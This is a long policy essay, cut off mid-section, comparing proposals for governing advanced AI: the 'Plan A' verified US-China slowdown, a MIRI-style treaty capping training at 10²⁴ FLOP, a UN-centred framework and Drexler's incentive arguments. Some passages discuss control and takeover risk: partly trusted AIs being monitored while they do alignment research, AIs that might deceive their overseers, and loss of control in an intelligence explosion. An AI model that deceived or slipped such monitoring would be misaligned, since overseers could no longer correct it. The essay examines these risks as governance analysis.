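If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that supervising AI will become a large part of people's jobs, people may never hand much control to AI. But supervision costs money, and according to the argument from competition, firms will cut such costs. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore strongest where laws or customers force every competitor to pay for supervision.

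A commenter on the *Nice-ish* essay defends muddling through, arguing that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains and steamships but could not have planned for all the consequences. The commenter adds that trying to plan too far ahead could make matters worse, and claims only that nobody has described a believable alternative, not that muddling through will probably work. This is a reasonable warning against rigid plans, but it is less helpful if the losses are permanent, because muddling through depends on being able to correct mistakes.

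A more hopeful reply is that cooperation could be a competitive advantage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AIs could find, negotiate and help enforce deals that benefit both sides. It cites work by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code and so, unlike people, can check how the other will respond before committing themselves. If this made agreements much easier to reach, groups that kept their promises could grow faster than groups that didn't. They could spend some of the gains on shared defences and the rest on things that make life worth living. Honesty and respect for other people's rights would then help a group survive, and such a coalition might avoid both erosion and domination by a single power.

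This would require AI to progress gradually enough for people to build the necessary tools, and nobody to gain a decisive strategic advantage before then. Defence would also have to use few enough resources to leave some for other purposes. Even then, people tend to gain from bargaining in proportion to what they can offer. A person whose labour is no longer worth anything and who owns no shares in AI companies has little to offer, so voluntary deals might not protect the people whom erosion threatens most.

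The coalition would also have to last. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that a culture of building only defensive technology could survive until 2200, because incentives often shape culture. The *Nice-ish* essay accepts that superintelligent AIs might agree to stop erosion, but only if they act while those that still care about anything beyond resources are dominant. At AI speeds, even a year's delay could be too long.

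### The common rules a plural world still needs

Most people who defend a world of many AI powers want some common rules, so few of them are defending a fractured world. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes many AI powers cooperating under shared protocols, institutions and norms. Buterin also specifies what he would regulate.

Buterin starts with liability, which would let people sue for the damage AI causes. Users would be liable first, but the companies that offer or develop an AI might be too, as might the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would encourage them to secure it. Courts could enforce this inside a country, but a hospital that lost its records to the AI of a company in a hostile bloc would need that company's government to recognise its claim. Liability also does little to restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

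If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working without three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so no government could exempt its own army, and random inspections would check the hardware. He calls this a stopgap to gain time for defence, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

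Governments may need a common rule for defensive programmes, because rivals can mistake protection for preparation to attack. If governments could prove that their new systems were purely defensive, each side could protect itself without frightening the other, even in areas where attack was somewhat cheaper than defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach needs the fewest international rules, because a country can take most of their resilience measures alone. But a country that keeps a software flaw secret leaves everyone who runs that software exposed. Buterin's chip scheme would need far more international agreement. Three bodies would all have to sign for the chips to keep running, so any one of them could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing. The United States and China would each have to believe that the other did not control any of these bodies.

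## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

Buterin's chip scheme would require the United States and China to trust three international bodies. In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues set out a plan under which the two governments would inspect each other instead. They call it Plan A and describe it year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. It is the most detailed current framework for a coordinated order.

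The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Its members expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive, and the plan delays it to 2040. In their story, the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments act as the group thinks they would in reality, including working against the United States when that benefits them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are forecasts. Larsen has since pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two.

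### From chip factories to a common ceiling

In the scenario, AI is the deciding issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the US president proposes a joint regime to China, which accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't a named author, explains the steps and gives his own opinions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The governments begin with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to make sure they do.

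Next, the two governments trace the chips that companies have already sold. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments can find many of the others through sales records. The paper estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and it assumes that each side may secretly keep the rest.

The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres called whitesites. Each country's auditors can enter the other's whitesites and check that the monitoring equipment works. Alexander thinks engineers would need one or two years to get that equipment ready. New chips go straight from the factory to a whitesite, so each government can see what almost all of the other's chips are doing.

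With that in place, the governments agree on a ceiling for how capable AI may be, and they raise it together. Existing companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, keep training AI and selling it worldwide. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. The companies must publish how they train their models, and Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and learn what values a company is putting into its AI. Publication would also help weaker companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear that a few company bosses or one president could control all the most capable AI.

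The ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, both sides halt near the level of the top human experts and put millions or even billions of these AIs to work, mainly on alignment. Security and constant monitoring are supposed to contain systems that people cannot yet trust. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years, if they were already aligned and not deceiving anyone. People would therefore first have to use AIs they only partly trust to make more trustworthy ones. This is probably the weakest technical step in the plan. If it fails, the halt can continue indefinitely.

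If the slowdown succeeds, around 2040 the governments give aligned AIs the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. A president would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them during a coup. In the story, an intelligence explosion follows soon after. Alexander says the timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them wait.

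### Why the authors do not want to go more slowly

The authors also consider long delays dangerous. The agreement could collapse before achieving much, a hidden project would have more time to work, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let small groups build dangerous AI on equipment that nobody could track. The authors therefore want the deal to achieve its goals within a decade or two.

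Alexander gives a reason to limit the delay that the scenario's main text leaves out. AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and people remain exposed to these while they wait for it. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 15%, each year of alignment research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, and other disasters add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. The first year of waiting removes 3 points of risk and adds 0.2. After about 12 years, another year removes about as much risk as it adds. If research cut the remaining risk by only a twentieth each year, the two would balance after about 26 years. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Alexander expects the right delay to be decades rather than centuries.

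### Why either government would sign

The United States leads in AI, so a deal that lets others catch up looks like a sacrifice. In the story, the US government concludes after several alarming new models that it cannot control events while the race continues, and its analysts warn that slowing down alone would help China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo also argued in a July podcast interview that superintelligence would be very useful in domestic power struggles, whereas a US president could not use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home. So even Americans who think AI will stay obedient have a reason to want limits. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, since Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress.

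China would share the fear of losing control, and the authors think it has an extra motive because it is behind, and a tie that both sides enforce would be better for it than losing. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this because China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI threatens them. They would have to change their minds within a few years to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo concedes that this would significantly weaken the case that China would want a deal. He replies that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more, because the side falling behind usually does. But both countries would have to sign, so the one that is ahead also needs a reason to.

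Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would like the deal because it gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably refuse it for the same reasons. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can confirm that both sides are keeping to the terms, but they cannot settle who should be ahead. Zvi accepts that it would be hard to find terms both governments would agree to. But he expects the gains from a deal to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and points out that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them. This is a reason to prepare terms in advance, though many other agreements that looked impossible were never reached.

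The authors also treat China as a single actor, although they model the US president, Congress and the AI companies separately. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that a deal could enrich ordinary Chinese people while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter replied that those leaders could lose their power or even their lives if China lost the race to superintelligence. That would be a strong motive to sign, but only if the leaders believed it.

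### What other countries and citizens would get

Other countries would join as observers with little real voting power. In return for following the rules, they would receive access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth AI creates. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That seems wrong for countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could make joint control of new chips much harder by refusing to take part. In Kokotajlo's account, the agreement eventually includes every country that controls part of the chip supply chain or a major AI programme.

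Rapid growth could also upset the balance of power between the US and China. If their economies started at the same size and the US grew by 150% a year while China grew by 100%, the US economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The governments therefore limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. They confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, partly so that nobody can secretly turn new medical technology into a biological weapon.

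By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people live on a citizens' dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Paying that to about 340 million people would cost some $540 trillion a year, roughly 18 times what the US economy produced in 2025, which would require far faster growth than any country has experienced. Zvi considers the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still be viable with much slower growth. Even a smaller dividend could matter politically, because voters who had lost their jobs would have less reason to support a deal that gave them nothing.

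### The odds and the other plans

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and defends it only by arguing that every alternative is worse. The range is not settled, since he had already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption when he discussed the plan with Lawfare, a US publication on law and security.

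Work on the plan is still useful even though the full version is unlikely to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, thinks worse or partial versions would still help, and that verification and openness about research would achieve a lot without the rest of the plan. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team also welcomes work on plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

The authors describe four other courses that the United States could take. In Plan B, it fights China by sabotaging rival AI projects to gain time. Plan C, "Burn the Lead", is named for using up a lead over rivals and largely follows AI 2027, but with people somewhat more aware of the danger. Plan D is a race to superintelligence. It is closest to the default trajectory, and Zvi thinks the world is mostly still on it. Plan S shuts down AI development altogether.

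The paper gives the most serious consideration to Plan S of the four, and one author wrote that it might be better than Plan A. The paper doesn't recommend Plan S because it argues that the plan would be hard to win support for and would probably break down. A commenter suggested making a breakdown less dangerous by destroying chip factories and the specialised machines inside them, which might take 10 to 20 years to replace. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret stock of chips would give its owner a larger advantage if everyone else had given theirs up.

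Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S for a different reason. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment research to convince themselves of wrong answers and carry on. But he doesn't consider Plan A hopeless, because he thinks attempting it could produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to shut AI development down.

### Computing power as dry tinder

Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres but holds back the research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that this could make the explosion far faster if the deal failed. He estimates that total computing power would be 100 times larger by 2033 than in 2030, and 100 times larger again by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times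 as fast.

| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | Share of computing power to destroy to return to the 2030 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | One year | None |
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | 99% |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day | 99.99% |

Kokotajlo accepts that extra computing power would make a renewed race faster, and he makes reversibility one of the plan's main principles. If the deal breaks down, the governments are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began. To make that threat believable, each side builds where its rival can easily strike. American companies put data centres in Mongolia, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, except that the governments arrange their vulnerability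 in advance.

The last column of the table shows how thorough the destruction would have to be. If a tenth of all computing power survived, the explosion would take about ten weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and about three days after one in 2040. Davidson also expects unused advances in software to accumulate, and bombing could not destroy those. The reply therefore reduces his worry considerably for the early years of the deal, but much less for the later ones.

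Governments might also hesitate to carry out the threat. By the mid-2030s most of the economy would run on these data centres, and evidence of a breach could be as ambiguous as under MAIM. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but only experts, who often disagree, might recognise an intelligence explosion. The critic also fears that a government could use the threat for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

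### Who decides and who watches

The paper describes in detail how governments would inspect chips but says little about how they would settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute goes to the president and Xi, who bargain and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The general rule is that practices are banned everywhere if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe. The critic objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by force or threats, and that they would want to know how disputes would be settled before giving a rival the power to wreck their economy.

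Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better structure. He thinks open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. His model for the deal is the American and Soviet war effort against Nazi Germany, when officials from the two hostile countries stayed in constant contact. But those governments had a common enemy who was already attacking them, and the danger from AI is easier to dispute.

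The deal would also give two governments great power over everyone else. Equipment in the data centres could let them read what people ask AI and what it answers, at a time when most businesses and political campaigns would depend on AI. The plan protects some of this privacy with rules against keeping customers' data, but it limits how many chips can have that protection. It allows the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with full protection, 100 million with weaker protection, and 100 billion with none. If companies used each allowance in full, about one millionth of the total would be fully protected. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so customers could not avoid the monitored data centres by running the best AI themselves.

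Ramez Naam, a technology writer, believes Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Kokotajlo answers that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He says Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with many more chips under privacy protection. This concession is useful because it suggests the most alarming limits may not be essential, but it leaves open what would make governments respect the privacy protections. One commenter pointed out that the governments in charge of any plan to spread power widely could instead agree on a nearly identical plan that keeps power for themselves.

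Buterin is less critical of the plan on this point. Mutual destruction would let any of a few powers shut down advanced computing for everyone, including itself. He prefers that to a system in which those powers could cut off their enemies and exempt themselves, although most countries would still be unable to restart computing that one of the powers had shut down.

AI companies might not remain privately owned under the deal either. Another commenter asked why a US government that considered AI this dangerous, and whose voters disliked AI companies, would not simply take them over. The proposal is for many companies to compete in the open, and a takeover would give one president far more power.

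### If progress is slower or safer than the authors expect

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, object to making sacrifices to guard against dangers they consider unproven. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if they had paused in 2023. Larsen replies that Plan A scales AI up quickly and halts only when the AI matches top human experts. That largely answers the question, because researchers would have very capable systems to study. Tabarrok also thinks companies will keep improving alignment because customers want it. But customers can punish only the failures they notice, not the hidden ones Kokotajlo warns about.

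Alexander tells accelerationists that progress under Plan A would be faster than what they expect without it, with a cure for cancer by 2035 and the economy doubling in some years. But this compares his forecast with theirs, and someone who expects ordinary progress has no reason to think that a treaty and inspections would produce such growth.

The main disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will improve. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, says Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Alexander is less worried and writes that in a slow world "none of this really matters". A reader of Astral Codex Ten disagreed, arguing that the plan would then delay useful inventions for no reason while problems such as falling birth rates continued. If AI stalled below the ceiling, the ceiling itself would do no harm, but companies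 would still have to publish their research and admit foreign inspectors, and both countries would have placed valuable data centres within a rival's reach.

Buterin does not know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appear within a set time. Each camp could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have already passed several warning signs they used to consider obvious without slowing down.

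## A treaty halt, a United Nations order, and a change of incentives

Plan A would let AI improve until it matched the best human experts, then use it to help solve alignment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues (2025) had already called that approach an irresponsible gamble, because the first AIs able to do the work might fail at it or be misaligned themselves. Their draft treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. It resembles Plan S, except that people could keep their chips and go on using the AI that exists when the treaty takes effect.

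### A ceiling below existing models

The treaty measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that the chips perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
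| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft contradicts itself on the middle band, since a note on the same article says that developers need only report such runs.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Most new general-purpose models would therefore be weaker than those already in use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they limit training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A low limit also leaves a margin in case better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation.

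### Finding and watching the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would look for the largest groups first. The table compares their timetable with the time a hidden cluster would need to reach the banned amount of training.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
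|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under a timetable in an appendix, the authorities have about as long to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer as a cheat would need to pass the limit with them. Larger clusters could pass it much sooner, but they are much harder to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably already track those with 10,000 chips or more. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register clusters of every size, which looks too short for the smallest.

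Inspectors would search sales records, satellite images and electricity use, and interview the people who build data centres. They might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre and could hide one. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. As under Plan A, inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Taiwan makes most of them, and it could accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

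Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slow network cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

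### Limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits useless. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after about four years, a training run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. If the treaty cut the yearly factor to 1.3, this would take nearly 18 years.

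The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, approaches other than machine learning, and better AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Teaching or publishing banned research would also breach the treaty. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could be very hard to detect.

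The research limits would also be hard to reconcile with free speech. US law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Applying the same rule to AI would affect many more people.

Changes in AI since mid-2025 have made the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's later findings about Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption. A government could obey every limit on training and still have thousands of copies of an existing model look for better algorithms. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.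 Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and gave it as a reason not to wait.

### Enforcement and the end of the halt

The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the treaty. Both would have to agree to any decision, and each could veto the technical body. They could admit other powerful states to the council later, and they would want as many countries as possible to sign the treaty. Only countries that signed could buy AI chips from members, which would give others a reason to join.

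A country that suspected a secret project could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This is a serious weakness, because they are the two countries most able to cheat on a large scale. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

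Punishments start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage or bomb the chips, including in countries that never signed. Other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This is close to MAIM, but the numerical limit on training adds the clear red line that MAIM lacks. The limit helps much less with forbidden research, which has no such number. A nuclear power might also retaliate if its data centre were bombed, whatever it had promised.

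A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A country that openly broke the treaty with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a thousand times over the limit in about four months. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay such a breakout by perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft instead allows the council to cap chip production, which would reduce the build-up of computing power that Davidson fears under Plan A.

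The halt has no end date. It might end once alignment researchers had years of success in solving problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, and they might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a precise test, and both the United States and China would have to agree to lift the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

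Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet. They suggest starting with a joint declaration on military and other uses of AI, then adding secure communication channels and confidential yearly reports on the most important systems, and trying out inspections before the limits take effect. Each step would be useful even if the two governments never reached the next.

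### A system with the United Nations at its centre

Under the halt, most countries would have to obey rules that two governments control. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead proposes a system in which all countries have a voice. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and universities in several countries, but nobody from the leading US AI companies.

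The World Internet Conference wants the UN General Assembly to authorise a platform to bring scattered national and regional rules together and help poorer countries benefit from AI. The platform would coordinate the UN bodies that already deal with parts of the subject, such as UNESCO on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards. It would also set standards and gradually turn them into binding duties through international conventions. Poorer countries would have lighter duties and would receive training, technology and money.

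Governments would share information about new models and accidents, test the most advanced models together, and accept one another's test results. In an emergency, they would follow agreed procedures to suspend a dangerous experiment, stop the use of a model, or freeze funding. To discourage cheating, the platform would assess how well each country complied, so that a breach would damage that country's reputation.

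These measures could make accidents less likely and easier to contain, but they would not stop a race. The recommended mechanisms include no deadline and no limit on training or ability. The United States and China could join every joint test and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. The platform would have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", but it is unclear whether this would let its staff enter a data centre against the owner's wishes. If it would not, the world could remain fractured despite having a permanent forum.

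The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in July 2026. In the list of mechanisms, the panel has the modest role of leading a multilingual public education network, aimed especially at young people, teachers and local groups in developing countries. The World Internet Conference also admires the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which regularly assesses the evidence for governments. An AI panel that did the same could be more useful than one that mainly educates the public, because rival blocs may not believe each other's safety tests. But its scientists would need access to companies' unreleased models.

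### Who would build such an order

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) doubts that those with power over AI want to build a global order. He is a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore and was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. He is reviewing a book by Matthijs Maas, not the conference's proposal, but most of his doubts apply to both.

His main objection concerns the word "we", which appears more than 400 times in Maas's book. People who say "we" need global rules have not explained why the states and companies that hold power would create them. A few companies decide what AI to build, how fast, and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but they only "called on" companies to respect human rights. An order run by states would therefore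 depend on each government controlling its own companies.

Chesterman thinks governments could do this if they wanted to, and US limits on chip exports show how much power states can still have. But a change of government can quickly reverse a policy. The Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce them. Under the UN proposal, Washington would also give up an advantage. The proposal criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for countries to manage chips and computing power jointly, so US officials may see it as a way for China to get the technology they now withhold.

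History gives little reason to expect a new order without a disaster. Chesterman points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments agreed on the agency's statute only in 1956. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was much quicker, but companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, and AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable AI. Climate change is a worse precedent for the UN proposal. The IPCC has helped establish a fairly clear scientific consensus, yet governments still struggle to act on it, and AI researchers are far from a similar consensus.

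When UN members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, Chesterman recalls, they had no interest in creating an ambitious institution and no money for one. That year, the UN counted only seven countries that belonged to all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and more than a hundred that belonged to none. Supporters of the UN could reply that this exclusion is why they want to include every country. Human rights law also began with broad, weak commitments that governments strengthened later. But that took decades, and Chesterman worries that there may not be that much time to do the same for AI.

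### Making cooperation the better choice

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks rival governments could come to want cooperation for selfish reasons. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together 27 articles he wrote over two years. A hypercapable world is one in which AI has enormously increased people's ability to design, make and use complicated things. Drexler wants to change what leaders believe they could gain from cooperation and lose from a race, and he does not propose a treaty or an institution.

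Drexler regards superintelligent AI as a resource that people can divide among limited tasks, rather than the single machine with its own goals that many people imagine. For example, several AI systems might propose plans for a new power grid while others looked for flaws. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out parts of it within fixed budgets, and other systems would check the work. Safety would come from this arrangement, so no single AI would have to be trustworthy. Drexler accepts that deception and misuse would remain dangers. If he is wrong about how well such arrangements control AI, the incentives he describes could lead governments to cooperate on a technology that none of them controls.

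Drexler's argument about incentives begins with abundance. Suppose a country has half of the world's wealth, and cooperation would make everyone a thousand times richer without changing its share. If it raced instead, it would have 90% of that larger total if it won and only what it has today if it lost. Drexler assumes that people value each doubling of wealth equally, so the country would race only if it thought it had more than a 92% chance of winning. If it valued every extra dollar equally, the threshold would be 56%.

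He argues that no government could justify such confidence, because it could not know what algorithms would come next, what its rivals were hiding, how good its own intelligence was, or who would win a conflict between AI systems. It would probably not find out before it had to decide. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams tend to take more precautions when they do not know how capable anyone is, which gives his argument some support. But a leader could still be wrongly confident, and fear of a hidden rival could make another leader race harder.

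Drexler says in a footnote that the argument from abundance also depends on the gain coming in one large step. If the world's wealth grew by only 10%, raising a share from 50% to 90% would, on the same assumption, be worth about six times as much as the growth itself. A government that decided year by year might therefore care more about its share than about growth, even if growth over all those years would make everyone rich. Abundance is also a poor argument for a long halt, because a halt would delay most of the new wealth.

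Wealth alone does not make a country safe, because a rich rival could still attack. Drexler therefore relies on *structured transparency*, which means revealing some facts while keeping others secret. For example, an AI could search the records of a military data centre and tell foreign inspectors only whether a banned project was running there. Software could remove secret details, restrict the questions inspectors may ask, or require several parties to approve each search. Ordinary inspections can show a rival how strong a country is as well as whether it is keeping its promises, and structured transparency might avoid this problem. But both sides would have to trust the software that controls what is hidden.

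Like Buterin, Drexler hopes that stronger defences would make rivals fear each other less. He puts more weight than Buterin does on governments using AI to build defences quickly and in coordination, while letting each other verify that these defences are useless for attack. He accepts that deterrence has kept the nuclear peace without complete verification, but thinks deterrence is too fragile to rely on.

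Leaders do not need to accept any of this yet. Drexler does not predict that they will, but he thinks governments could make a "late pivot," competing until growing pressure makes them look for an alternative. Analysts could prepare that alternative now, without official support. He thinks even a military build-up could help if a rival took it as a warning about what continued competition would bring. But the rival might see it as a threat, since new weapons look much the same in either case.

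### The missing route

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, which is sympathetic to Drexler, says he leaves important questions mostly unanswered. These include how a hypercapable world could go badly wrong, at what points events could turn out differently and how people could influence them, when people would want AI agents that pursue goals of their own even if safer systems were available, and what happens if AI becomes so expensive that only a few companies can compete. It adds that Drexler touches on some of these, but not enough for most readers to learn much from his answers.

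This gap is serious in a plan but less so in a description of what is possible. Better incentives help only if rivals notice them in time, believe the others have noticed them too, and can agree on terms. A late pivot could come after one company had already gained a decisive lead or lost control of its AI. A government that saw all the benefits of cooperation might still refuse to be the first to admit inspectors. Drexler gives governments a reason to want an agreement, but someone would still have to negotiate its limits and inspections, which Plan A and the halt proposal try to work out.

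| Framework | Who must join | Limits | Checks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | The United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | A shared ceiling that rises to the level of top human experts, then a halt | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres; open research | One or two years to prepare the monitoring equipment; superintelligence around 2040 |
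| Treaty halt (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with few exceptions; bans on some research | Inspectors at chip sites, interviews, spying and whistleblowers | Largest clusters on day 1, the smallest within 120 days or two years; the halt could last decades |
| United Nations order (World Internet Conference) | Ideally all countries | Shared standards and later conventions, with no set ceiling on AI | Joint tests, accident reports and reviews of compliance | No deadline; global negotiations usually take years |
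| Change of incentives (Drexler) | The rival powers, with no fixed list | None set in advance | Structured transparency and proof that new weapons are defensive | Analysts prepare now; governments could change course under pressure, at no set date |

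## Whether the world is already splitting, and whether rivals will still deal

All four frameworks need rival governments that are still willing to deal with each other. In late 2026 the United States and China lead separate AI organisations and restrict what they sell to one another. But their presidents have met three times this year, and Sky News Arabia reports that they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

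### Two organisations with different jobs

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply of the physical things AI needs, such as minerals, energy, chips and data centres. According to an analysis in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, its declaration had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Australia and India. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the same summit. The Pax Silica signatories intend to jointly export complete "AI stacks", everything from the chips to the software that runs on them.

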